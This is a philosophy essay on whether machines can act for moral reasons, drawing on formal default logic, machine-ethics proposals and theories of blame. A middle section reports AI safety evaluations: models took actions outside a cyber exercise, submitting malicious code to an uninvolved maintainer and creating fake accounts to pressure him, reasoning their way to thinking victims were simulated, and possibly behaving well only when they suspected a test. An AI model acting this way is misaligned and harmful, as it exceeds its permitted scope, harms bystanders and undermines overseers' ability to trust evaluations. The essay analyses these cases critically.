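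Ho's claim fails on the belief-relative view. If the robot has no beliefs, it has no reason to save the girl, even when she is splashing in front of its camera. If it does have beliefs, its reasons depend on them, and a manufacturer could free its robots from any requirement to rescue children by leaving out the software that recognises a child. The evidence-relative view avoids this result only if the robot's reasons depend on what a competently designed robot would have detected, rather than on what its own software could detect.

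## How could a machine follow reasons it does not understand?

Suppose the robot's cameras have picked up the girl, so that she is within its perspective by any reasonable standard. The robot still has to get from the fact that she is drowning to the conclusion that it ought to pull her out. Logicians have worked out a way to take this step that a simple program can follow, so even Ho's robot, which comprehends no reasons, could take it.

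### Reasons as default rules

People often draw conclusions they would withdraw if they learned more. If you hear that an animal is a bird, you conclude that it can fly, but you take this back if you learn that it is a penguin. A rule that supports a conclusion in this provisional way is a default rule. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the philosopher John Horty uses default rules to model reasons for action. The premise of such a rule states a reason, and its conclusion states what the reason favours.

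Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, restate Horty's theory so that they can build it into a machine. It has three parts:

- a set of facts, including facts about which actions rule each other out
- a set of default rules, each leading from a fact to an action
- a priority ordering, which ranks some rules above others and may leave some pairs unranked.

A scenario is any selection of the rules that an agent might go by. Relative to a given scenario, a rule can have four properties:

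- It is *triggered* if the facts, together with the conclusions of the rules in the scenario, imply its premise.
- It is *conflicted* if the facts and those conclusions imply that its own conclusion is false.
- It is *defeated* if some triggered rule with a higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, rules out its conclusion.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated.

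A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. An ideal reasoner would select these rules. On the version of the theory relevant here, an agent ought to do something if this follows from the facts and the selected rules in every proper scenario.

### A promised delivery and a drowning child

Suppose a robot has promised to deliver a parcel by noon. At five to twelve it passes a pond where a child is drowning, and it has no time both to save her and to deliver the parcel. There are three relevant facts: the robot made the promise, the child is drowning, and the robot cannot do both things. There are two rules:

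- Promise rule: if the robot has promised to deliver by noon, it delivers by noon.
- Rescue rule: if a child is drowning, the robot rescues her.

The rescue rule has priority. Both rules are triggered in every scenario, because their premises are among the facts. With two rules there are four possible scenarios:

| Rules in the scenario | Promise rule | Rescue rule | Binding rules | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
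| Neither | Defeated | Binding | Rescue | No |
| Promise | Defeated | Conflicted | None | No |
| Rescue | Conflicted and defeated | Binding | Rescue | Yes |
| Both | Conflicted and defeated | Conflicted | None | No |

If the robot goes by the promise rule alone, it will deliver the parcel, which rules out the rescue, so the rescue rule is conflicted. But the promise rule is defeated, because the rescue rule outranks it. Neither rule is binding, so the scenario shouldn't include the promise rule. If the robot goes by both rules, their conclusions contradict the fact that it can't do both, so each rule is conflicted. Only the scenario with the rescue rule alone contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. So the robot ought to rescue the child.

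The promise rule is still triggered even though it is defeated, which is how a pro tanto reason should work. If it were only ten o'clock, the robot could do both things, the third fact would not hold, and both rules would be binding.

If nobody has ranked the rules, there are two proper scenarios, one with each rule. The robot ought to deliver or rescue, but the logic does not determine which. Horty also considers a reading on which the robot is in a dilemma, because it ought to deliver and ought to rescue but can't do both.

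### What the logic leaves open

The premises concern a promise, a child and the time available, not the robot's mind. If only beings with minds can make promises, the first fact can be that the shop promised the customer a delivery by noon. A program needs some record of these facts, but it can derive the conclusion by comparing symbols, without understanding what drowning is. Conforming to reasons without comprehension would then mean doing what follows from the facts, the rules and the ordering, because a program has worked out what follows.

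However, people have to supply the rules and the ordering, and the philosophical dispute reappears there. The rescue rule assumes that a child's danger counts in favour of *this robot's* rescuing her, which is the step in Ho's argument that internalists reject. An internalist could write a different rule, and the logic would work equally well with it: if a child is drowning *and the robot has a goal that saving her would serve*, the robot rescues her. This rule is never triggered for a robot that wants only to deliver parcels, so the promise rule is the only binding one and the robot ought to deliver the parcel.

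A formal description of how a machine conforms to reasons would also work for a smoke alarm, with one rule leading from fire to making a noise. So such a description can't establish that the reasons are the machine's own.

The ordering also limits how reasons can combine. Suppose the robot promised to deliver the parcel, and the parcel contains medicine that a patient needs today. If the rules about promises and medicine each rank below the rescue rule, the rescue rule defeats both, however important they are together. Designers who thought the two reasons together outweighed the reason to rescue would have to write a separate rule for the combination. A system of numerical weights, like the one a designer might use for the rescue in *I, Robot*, could add the weights of the two reasons.

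### A package, a bridge and a moral judge

Baum and colleagues use Horty's logic to constrain a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards. Their example is a grid with land to the north and south and a narrow bridge across the water between them. The program earns its reward by carrying a package from one shore to the other as fast as possible. People wander about at random and sometimes fall off the bridge. The program also knocks them off if it moves onto their square. Anyone in the water eventually drowns unless the program pulls them out.

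Like the parcel robot, the program has no incentive to help anyone, because its reward is for fast deliveries. So the paper adds a filter called a moral shield. Before each move, the filter checks which morally relevant facts hold, finds a scenario that matches them and removes every move that doesn't fit what the scenario requires, leaving the program to choose from the rest. For example, if the scenario requires the program to wait for someone to cross the bridge, it can do anything except move towards the bridge.

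The program starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge", who could be a human observer. When the program does something impermissible, the judge tells it what it should have done and for what reason. Suppose one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the way. The program has a rule for each situation but has not ranked them, so it picks one at random, in this case the rule to wait. The judge objects that it should have rescued the person in the water because that person was drowning. The program then ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule, so next time it will go to the rescue, even if this means knocking the other person into the water. Baum and colleagues admit that the right answer here isn't obvious, and they aim only for conduct that good reasons can justify.

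People correct each other in much the same way, by saying what someone should have done and why. But the program stores the "why" only as a link between a label for a situation and a type of action. Nothing in it represents what is bad about drowning. It doesn't learn what a rescue is either, because the designers specify in advance which moves begin one.

The paper distinguishes between an action supported by the reasons that exist and one supported by the reasons the agent *has*. In practice, the program counts as having a reason once the corresponding rule is in its memory. Someone who thinks having a reason requires the ability to grasp it would say the program has only a record of what other people regard as reasons.

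The paper works through the bridge example by hand, reports no experiments, and leaves evaluation to later research. One difficulty for that research is that judges may disagree. If one judge tells the program to put rescuing first and another tells it to put waiting first, each rule will outrank the other, making the ordering inconsistent.

### Rules with variables

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues develop the approach further in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026). They share the usual view that normative reasons are facts, and they say in a footnote that they treat machines *as if* they were moral agents, without claiming that machines are. Ho similarly adopts the behaviourist conception as a working assumption.

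The main change to Horty's theory is to let rules contain variables, so that a general rule such as "if information X is sensitive, protect X" can apply to any piece of information. The system stores general rules and derives specific ones from them for each situation.

Their example is a therapy chatbot that has the rule about sensitive information and another rule to follow any wish the patient expresses. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the chatbot protects it and does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The system adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the rule about sensitive information. But if the patient also asks the chatbot not to intervene, the new rule conflicts with the rule about wishes, and nobody has ranked those two. The logic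 then permits either response, and the rest of the system has to choose.

Rules with variables create a similar problem for rescues, because this system never ranks one application of a rule above another application of the same rule. The rule "if X is drowning, rescue X" would apply to both the detective and the girl in *I, Robot*, so by itself it would allow the robot to save either of them. To get a definite answer, the designers would have to add a rule about the odds of survival or about children, which is the choice they had to make in the first place.

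The therapy chatbot illustrates the approach but does not test it. Jahn and colleagues say that two small trial programs, one based on reinforcement learning and one on a language model, show the approach is feasible. They plan to study how reliably a full system would follow its rules and whether it could learn from the advice of real human overseers.

### Could a reward be a reason?

Few researchers in machine ethics build explicit reasons into their systems. Knoks and Slavkovik cite Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2026) as one of a handful of exceptions. More often, researchers give a reinforcement learner an extra reward for behaving well and let it learn how to do so. Could the reward itself be a reason? If so, a penalty for ignoring a drowning child would be a reason not to ignore her.

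Knoks and Slavkovik think this interpretation is possible but strained. Their objection to single numbers applies here too, since a promise and a threat to someone's life are different kinds of reason. A reward could instead measure how good an action is in some respect, but an action such as smoking is good in one respect and bad in another.

They apply their analysis to three existing proposals. In the first, by Abel and colleagues in 2016, a program doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can act immediately or ask someone first. The program learns to ask and then do whatever the answer favours, which Abel and colleagues present as the sensible policy. But if the answer is that killing is ethical, killing the three people earns a reward of 3, so it is the morally best action by the program's standard. The example may be partly a joke, but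 it shows how completely a machine of this kind depends on the standard people give it.

In the second proposal, by Noothigattu and colleagues in 2019, a program plays the video game Pac-Man and learns from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. It learns a mixture of the value of scoring points and the intended moral penalty for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no separate moral standard by which to call its behaviour moral.

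They prefer a third approach, by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, that gives each value its own reward and ranks the values. This allows for different kinds of moral reason. But the ranking is the same in every situation, whereas most philosophers think the relative importance of two considerations can change. A child's welfare matters more than a promise to meet for dinner when the child is drowning, but perhaps not when the child wants another biscuit. Horty's ordering has the same limitation if it is fixed, although designers can write narrower rules for special cases.

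They say that someone who gives money to a medical charity *because* people are dying gets things right, and that someone who gives in order to look good does not. When they apply the same idea to a reinforcement learner, they count an action as fitting if it belongs to the strategy that earns the most reward. This difference matters for Ho's robot, because a learner could respond fittingly without responding to what makes the action right, which a human donor could not.

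### Do language models understand reasons?

Ho stipulated that his robot comprehends nothing. This is a fair description of the programs above, but less clearly of current AI. Language models discuss moral reasons at length, and developers use them to run agents that make plans and carry out long tasks. Models have had mixed results on tests of moral judgment.

One way to study the question is to test whether models reason correctly about obligation and permission. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 640 problems that each gave a premise and asked whether a conclusion followed. For example, if you are not permitted to litter, it follows that you must not litter. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best of the five models tested, answering 84% correctly from instructions alone and 97% when it also saw a solved example of each type. These models date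 from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable.

GPT-4o did worst on some inferences that look simple. It often failed to infer that an obligatory act is permitted. In one case, it rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". The researchers counted this as an error, but the answer was defensible, since "can choose" suggests that you may also decline. They attribute some of the inconsistency to wording like this.

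A more serious weakness is that common sense interfered with logical reasoning, as it does in people. GPT-4o correctly answered 94% of the problems whose content fitted common sense and 72% of those whose content did not, such as one with the premise that parents have no obligation to care for their children.

This study provides little evidence for or against comprehension. GPT-4o got 87% of the problems right when they contained made-up words, including one about whether it is obligatory to "flibbertigibbet". Nobody knows what that means, so understanding an action can't be necessary for reasoning correctly about whether it is obligatory. A program that ran Horty's logic would make no mistakes of this kind, even though it would understand nothing. And people who reason badly about "must" and "may" can still understand why a drowning child matters.

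### The argument that optimisers cannot follow norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that today's language models could not respond to norms however well they performed on such tests. The argument sets aside consciousness and concerns only how the models work. It goes roughly as follows:

1. To be governed by norms, a system must be able to treat some boundaries as absolute instead of trading them off against other goals.
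2. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross such a boundary, without first calculating whether stopping would score best.
3. Developers train language models by turning people's preferences into a single score and adjusting the model to maximise it.
4. So for these models every boundary has a price, and they stop only when stopping scores well.

Sarma concludes that such models only imitate norm-governed behaviour. One of Sarma's examples is a 2023 court case in which lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it answered yes. On Sarma's view, ChatGPT was never subject to a norm against making unsupported claims, so it did not break one. It produced the sort of answer its training had rewarded.

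The step from 3 to 4 is doubtful. The score guides training, but a trained model does not normally use it when producing an answer. Natural selection also favoured our ancestors by a single measure, roughly how many surviving descendants they left, yet some of those descendants would not torture a child whatever the benefit. Sarma accepts that people use optimisation in some of their thinking and insists only that something in them lies outside it. Whether a trained model contains anything similar depends on what it has learned, and the form of the training score does not settle that.

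The first step is also too strong as a general account of responding to reasons. Most reasons are pro tanto, meaning that other reasons can outweigh them, and a good agent will break a promise to save a life. A system that weighed reasons well without treating any as absolute would still seem to respond to them.

The moral shield seems to meet the first condition, because it removes forbidden moves instead of penalizing them. It may not meet the second, because Sarma wants an alarm that does not rely on inference, and the shield works by inference. But if engineers replaced the shield with a simpler switch that met both conditions, the switch would be governed by norms on Sarma's account, yet understand nothing. So even if the argument succeeds, it isn't really about comprehension.

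### Acting from a principle

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, are more optimistic about what machines could do in principle. They start from John Rawls's view that a person, for political purposes, is anyone who can form and pursue a conception of a good life and who has a sense of justice. A sense of justice involves understanding principles of justice, applying them, and acting *from* them and not merely in accordance with them. Acting from a principle is close to acting for a reason, and acting in accordance with a principle is close to conforming to one.

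They argue that neither capacity requires sentience. Understanding a principle, for Rawls's purposes, means knowing what it says and the general beliefs that justify it, and applying it means judging particular cases. An examiner could test a machine on both. They think Rawls's main concern with acting from a principle was reliability, although it looks harder for a machine because it seems to depend on having the right motive. Someone who acts from a principle will keep to it even when breaking it would benefit them, unlike someone who obeys it only while it suits them. A machine with no feelings could be reliable in this way.

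If they are right, conforming to a reason differs from acting for it at least partly in what the agent would do in other circumstances. This makes the difference much easier to study. It also brings Ho's robot closer to acting for reasons than Ho suggests, because the robot is supposed to behave well across all of everyday life, though it would still fail the requirement of understanding.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think there is a good initial case that current language models can reliably follow norms that people specify for them. They cite Beckmann and Queloz, who argued in 2026 that research on how these models work internally is incompatible with the view that the models only imitate patterns in language. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe any current system has either of Rawls's capacities in a stable enough form, and they doubt that future models will acquire them unless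 developers deliberately build them in.

### Stating that an attack would do harm, and attacking

Tests run in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, bear directly on this kind of reliability. In a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

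In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated. If it believed this, it was mistaken about the facts, like the man who took petrol for gin, and may not have ignored any reason it recognised. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an October report for the institute.

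They took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before it submitted the malicious code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet connection was real. From each edited summary, they let the model continue its task with simulated tools, so that it could not hurt anyone, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

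After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

The father in Ho's example does what his daughter's danger gives him reason to do, without stopping to think about it. By contrast, Mythos 5 attacked even though it could state the reason against attacking when someone asked.

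Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in only three models, all Anthropic's.

The gap does not by itself show that the models lack any understanding of harm, though they may have only learned to produce the right answer when someone asks about it. People also do things that they would call dangerous if asked, such as reading messages while driving, and nobody concludes that they don't know what a crash is. The questions and the attacks took place in separate runs, so a model that attacked had not just said that attacking was wrong, and it may never have considered the matter. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning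 about harm to real people or systems.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of completing the task. If so, the model's fault is more like a person's habit of believing whatever makes a plan seem acceptable than a failure to understand reasons.

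### Holding back for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They then looked at the models' written reasoning in the runs where the models held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
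| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows show how little conduct alone reveals. Neither Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, nor GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, ever tried to deliver the code. But judging by its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it conformed to the reason against harming people without acting for it. It might well attack if the obstacles disappeared. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, which looks much more like acting for a reason.

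This evidence has two weaknesses. Written reasoning may not reflect what actually produces a model's behaviour, and the researchers had no independent way to check whether it did. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. If Opus 5.5 held back because it suspected a test, it was complying only while compliance suited it, and might behave differently when it thought nobody was watching. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model stated that its tools' output was fabricated.

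Still, some of these models are probably not much like Ho's robot. If Opus 5 sometimes refrains from an attack because the attack would hurt someone, it can act for that reason, and the response constraint gives no ground to deny that the reason applies to it. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It usually stopped when its summary included an instruction to stop, but this shows only that it can follow an instruction, and no amount of information about a real victim stopped it. An externalist could compare it to the father who knows that his daughter is drowning and stays on the bank. Someone who doubts that Mythos 5 understands its own answers will think this comparison overstates what it knows.

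## Is the fault wrongdoing, malfunction or grounds for blame?

According to Ho, a robot that watches the girl drown is "morally faulty". People use "faulty" of kettles as well as of conduct, so the phrase could mean at least three things:

- The robot acted wrongly, because morality required it to save her and it didn't.
- The robot is defective, because it didn't do what its makers designed it to do.
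- The robot deserves blame, so people would be right to resent it for what it did.

Whether an act is wrong and whether the agent deserves blame are separate questions, even when the agent is human. If objectivists are right, the man whose light switch burned his neighbour acted wrongly, but nobody should blame him. A nurse who gives a patient the correct drug while hoping it will kill him acts permissibly, but she seems to deserve blame. In a footnote about *I, Robot*, Ho cites accounts on which someone can deserve blame for a permissible act to explain why the detective's attitude might still be reasonable, even though the robot was permitted to save him.

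Machines can be defective without doing anything wrong. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives the example of a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature. The thermometer is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it.

A machine can also do harm while working perfectly. *Moral zombies* (Véliz 2021) describes algorithms that find customers for American for-profit colleges by looking for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The colleges then sell these people expensive degrees that don't improve their job prospects. An algorithm that finds such people isn't defective, and any wrongdoing seems to lie with the people who use it.

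An autonomous weapon can work properly and still be used to commit a war crime. If a drone bombs a hospital because a commander entered the hospital's coordinates, the commander has committed a war crime, and the drone has neither malfunctioned nor made a mistake. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, overlooks this possibility when it claims that such weapons cannot commit war crimes and "can only malfunction or make mistakes".

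### Four robots at the pond

Suppose a town has bought two models of robot. Its rescue robots are supposed to save anyone in trouble in the water, and in daily life they behave as well as a decent person. Its litter robots fetch bottles and bags out of the pond. They can recognise people, so as not to bump into them, and they are strong enough to lift a child, but nobody designed them to save anyone. Four of these robots pass the pond on different days while a child is drowning:

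- A rescue robot identifies the child, calculates that it can reach her, and carries on along the path.
- Another rescue robot's camera has just broken, and nothing else could have told the robot that a child was there.
- A litter robot identifies the child as a person and goes on looking for bottles.
- Another litter robot has a bug that makes it classify the child as a large bottle, so it lifts her out and leaves her by the bin.

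The table is based on two assumptions that Ho also makes: the child's danger gives any robot that could save her a reason to do so, and nobody should blame a robot. The last column is for a person in the same position.

| Robot | Does it fail to do what reasons require? | Is it defective? | Does it deserve blame? | Would a person deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue robot that ignores her | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
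| Rescue robot with a broken camera | Only if undetectable facts count | Yes | No | No |
| Litter robot that ignores her | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Litter robot that lifts her out by mistake | No | Yes | No | No |

How much blame a person deserves depends little on their job description. A park keeper who watched a child drown and explained that his job was to pick up litter would deserve nearly as much blame as a lifeguard who let the child drown.

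The litter robot that ignores the child is the most useful case for interpreting Ho, because an engineer would find nothing in it to repair. If it is morally at fault, then moral fault is not a kind of malfunction. Ho's own example can't show this, because his robot is supposed to behave as well as a good human, so it is also defective when it ignores the girl.

It isn't clear, though, that Ho can say the litter robot is at fault. It counts as a moral agent on the behaviourist conception, but perhaps only in activities where it matches good humans, as a self-driving car may in driving. The litter robot matches good humans at collecting litter but not at rescuing people. If it is not a moral agent with respect to rescues, it is not at fault for failing to attempt one.

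This would mean that only robots that are normally good at rescuing people could be morally at fault for not doing so, and in practice those will be the robots that engineers designed for the job. Every robot that was morally at fault for ignoring a child would then also be defective, and it would be hard to say what the word "morally" added. A robot could still be defective without being morally at fault, as the litter robot with the bug is, because it did exactly what the child's danger favoured. Its makers should still repair it, since next time it may drag a swimmer out of the water.

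An internalist who thinks none of these robots had a reason to save the child could still follow Foot's early view and say that some of them broke a moral norm. A more basic objection is that nothing a robot does can be wrong.

### The case against calling it wrongdoing

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves defended a view of this kind in 2017. Semler explains in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) that, on their argument, robots lack phenomenal consciousness (there is nothing it is like to be one), so they cannot make moral decisions or act for reasons, and are therefore not moral agents. If they are right, a robot's rolling past the pond is just something that happens, like a branch drifting by. The robot did not act wrongly, although it would have been better if it had saved the child, and its makers may have acted wrongly.

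This objection would remain even if Ho were right that the child's danger is a reason for the robot. One reply is that people can do wrong without acting for any reason. A lifeguard who has dozed off isn't acting for a reason when he fails to save a drowning child, but he has still failed to do what he ought to. However, a lifeguard is at least capable of acting for reasons, and that may be why he has moral obligations even while he is asleep.

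Véliz reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity and betray their friends just as people do, but they never feel empathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in some respects, and that neither algorithms nor zombies are moral agents, because nobody who has never felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it. If you ask a zombie to stop standing on your foot because it hurts, it may step off, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave.

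In another of Véliz's examples, a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She writes that the person's need is "an instruction" for the robot rather than a reason. The robot has no desire to help and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. You can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons as you can a person.

Mythos 5 fits this description surprisingly well, since an instruction usually stopped its attack when evidence of a real victim did not. Opus 5.5 fits it less well, since it held back without such an instruction.

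The example is less effective as an argument against Ho, though. Strictly speaking, the instruction is the rule in the robot's software. The shopper's aching arms only trigger it, and they would ache whether or not anyone had written the rule. Véliz also says that, for moral agents, a reason is something they care about. An externalist would deny this even about people, because the indifferent father has a reason to save a daughter he doesn't care about. So Véliz may have shown that the robot doesn't respond to the shopper's need *as* a reason, but not that her need isn't a reason for the robot.

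Véliz also argues on practical grounds that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design, commission and audit them will escape blame and become more careless. Punishing a robot, in her view, would be only for show, because locking it in a cell takes away nothing it values. This is a good reason not to blame robots *instead of* people. But blaming one party needn't reduce the blame on another. If a gang leader sends someone to rob a bank, both are guilty. So the argument doesn't show that the robot did nothing wrong.

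### Could something without feelings do wrong?

Semler imagines a team that can give a robot any capacity except consciousness, and argues that the robot could still be a moral agent. Much of human thought, such as believing that Switzerland is a country, involves no particular feeling. Pain is a harder case, but people often think about other people's pain without feeling it themselves. A robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations.

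Understanding *why* something is wrong seems to require more. Semler uses Alison Hills's account, on which such understanding consists of abilities such as following an explanation, giving one in your own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. None of these obviously requires feelings. Véliz says that an agent must "feel the pull" of a reason in order to change course because of it. Semler replies that people sometimes do what they think is right while their feelings pull them the other way. And if we discovered that someone had made many sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

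Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, defends a different argument, called the Epistemic Challenge. People are good at telling who is a moral agent, even though they don't know whether anyone else is conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. To avoid the obvious reply that people do know other humans are conscious, Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is uncertain. But this weakens the argument, because people are much less obviously good at telling which non-humans are moral agents, given that philosophers still disagree about robots.

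Some writers look for a mechanical substitute for moral feelings. A robot that makes errors needs an internal state that prompts it to revise its picture of the world so that it doesn't repeat them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this state "machine guilt" and describes it as the functional counterpart of human guilt. The robot that ignored the child might enter such a state afterwards and be more likely to save the next one. But a spam filter also revises its rules when a user marks a hidden message as genuine, and few people would call that guilt. Human guilt also involves seeing that one has done wrong.

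Ho can't simply adopt Semler's defence, because Semler's robot has moral concepts and takes considerations as reasons, while Ho's robot lacks comprehension as well as feelings. If Semler's defence works, it shows only that something without feelings could do wrong.

### Responsibility as reliable conformity

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, requires much less for moral responsibility. On this account, an agent is morally responsible if it can reliably behave in accordance with its society's moral norms, whatever is going on inside it. A robot could do this without understanding anything.

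The argument starts from how people hold one another responsible. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house, but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match, and his friend resents him for it. The resentment makes breaking a promise unpleasant, so he is less likely to break the next one. It doesn't teach him a new reason, because he already knew that he ought to keep his promises. If he then keeps them, people rarely ask whether he does so for his friends' sake or to avoid another scene, and they couldn't easily check. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame mainly train people to behave well, and that the agency these practices reflect is therefore just the capacity to conform.

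But people who can't observe motives directly still care about them. If the friend learns that the man missed the move because he was in hospital, he should stop resenting him, even though the man's absence was just as inconvenient. Gogoshin could reply that a stay in hospital, unlike a love of football, doesn't suggest that the man will fail to turn up again. But if the man has a chronic illness and probably *will* fail to turn up again, his friend would be wise to ask someone else next time, but still shouldn't resent him.

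The account also gives strange results in the pond case. If the rescue robot is normally reliable and ignores one child, it is a responsible agent that has done something wrong. If it ignored every child it met, it would lack the capacity to conform to moral norms and would not be responsible for ignoring any of them. Gogoshin also holds that adult humans who consistently break moral norms lack this capacity, even though other people treat them as responsible. But most of us would think a lifelong thief is more to blame than someone who steals once.

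Gogoshin admits that it might never be appropriate to blame a robot, since a robot can't feel guilty and forgiving it would make little sense. Gogoshin's proposed solution relies on the philosopher Angela Smith's distinction between being blameworthy and being someone whom others should actively blame. For example, a woman who behaved badly towards her sister thirty years ago may still be blameworthy, even though everyone now has good reason to let it drop. The distinction is sound, but in a case like this, blame would once have made sense. If blaming a robot could never make sense, it is hard to see what calling it blameworthy adds to saying that it behaved badly.

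### Why resentment has no proper object

Ho thinks nobody should blame the robot because, as Strawson pointed out, resentment responds to the quality of someone's will. Imagine the girl's mother, who can't swim, shouts to a man on the far bank, and he glances over and keeps walking. She resents him because walking on shows how little her daughter's life matters to him. If she learns he is blind and deaf, she will realise he meant nothing by it, and her resentment should fade.

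Ho denies that a robot is even indifferent when it turns its camera towards the girl and rolls on, although it may look just as callous as the man. Ho's reason is that indifference is a state of the will, and the robot has no will.

Resentment between people can lead to an apology. Ho suggests that a human who had saved the detective in *I, Robot* against his wishes might have told him that she was sorry and had meant no disrespect. He might have forgiven her, and this could have repaired their relationship. A robot could produce the same words, but they would not express any goodwill.

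Ho would redirect the mother's resentment to the people who designed or deployed the robot, and sometimes this is clearly right. If the town knew that its rescue robots occasionally ignored children, and kept them on patrol to save money, the mother has good reason to resent the officials who decided this. But the makers may have tested the robot thoroughly and missed an error that nobody could reasonably have found. And it was hardly wrong of the town to buy a machine that only collects litter. In these cases nobody showed ill will or indifference towards the girl, so there may be nobody the mother can properly resent. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and it means we can't assume that blame always passes from a machine to some human. The gap isn't unique to robots, since children also drown in accidents that are nobody's fault.

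Ho can consistently say that the robot is morally at fault and that nobody should blame it, because people sometimes do wrong without deserving blame. But in the usual cases, an excuse explains why someone who *can* deserve blame doesn't deserve it this time, whereas Ho's robot can never deserve it. The closest human comparison may be a toddler who pushes his brother into a pond. Nobody should blame him, but most people would also hesitate to say that he violated a moral obligation, even if, to teach him, they told him that it was wrong.

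### Can the parents demand an answer?

Even if the parents shouldn't blame the robot, they will want to know why it left their daughter in the water. Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, distinguishes accountability, which involves blame, from answerability. Someone is answerable for what they did if others can justifiably demand an explanation from them. Kropf argues that care robots can be answerable without being accountable.

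In Kropf's main example, a care robot called NAO is leading a group discussion in a nursing home when it discloses a resident's personal information. This affects the resident's interests just as much as if a fellow resident had told everyone, so Kropf thinks the resident can demand an explanation from NAO. The resident can do so even though NAO had no bad intentions, because people can be answerable for things they didn't intend. For example, if a robot bumps into a nurse, who then knocks hot coffee over a patient, the patient can still ask the nurse what happened.

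Kropf holds that a morally good explanation must be sincere and appeal to standards that other people could accept. Robots can meet the requirement about standards because people build suitable ones into them. They can be sincere only in the minimal sense that their reports reliably match the processes that guided their behaviour. Full sincerity would also require something like reflection or moral commitment, which Kropf thinks current systems lack. If NAO says it is sorry, it gives an answer without expressing remorse.

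The rescue robot might report that it had identified a child, estimated that it could reach her in time, and prioritized finishing its patrol. Her parents would have good reason to want this report. But a flight recorder can also reliably show why an aircraft crashed, and nobody thinks that the recorder owes the victims' families an explanation; they demand one from the airline. Kropf objects that asking only the designers would neglect the robot's own contribution. That doesn't seem right, because investigators can learn all about that contribution from the robot's records without supposing that the robot *owes* anyone an answer.

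The town might try to give the robot a duty to save people by appointing it as a lifeguard. But the philosopher Seumas Miller argues that the duties of institutional roles often depend on moral duties, which would make it hard for robots to have them if robots are not moral agents. On this view, a human lifeguard who ignores a child neglects her duty, while a robot lifeguard that does the same only fails to do its job.

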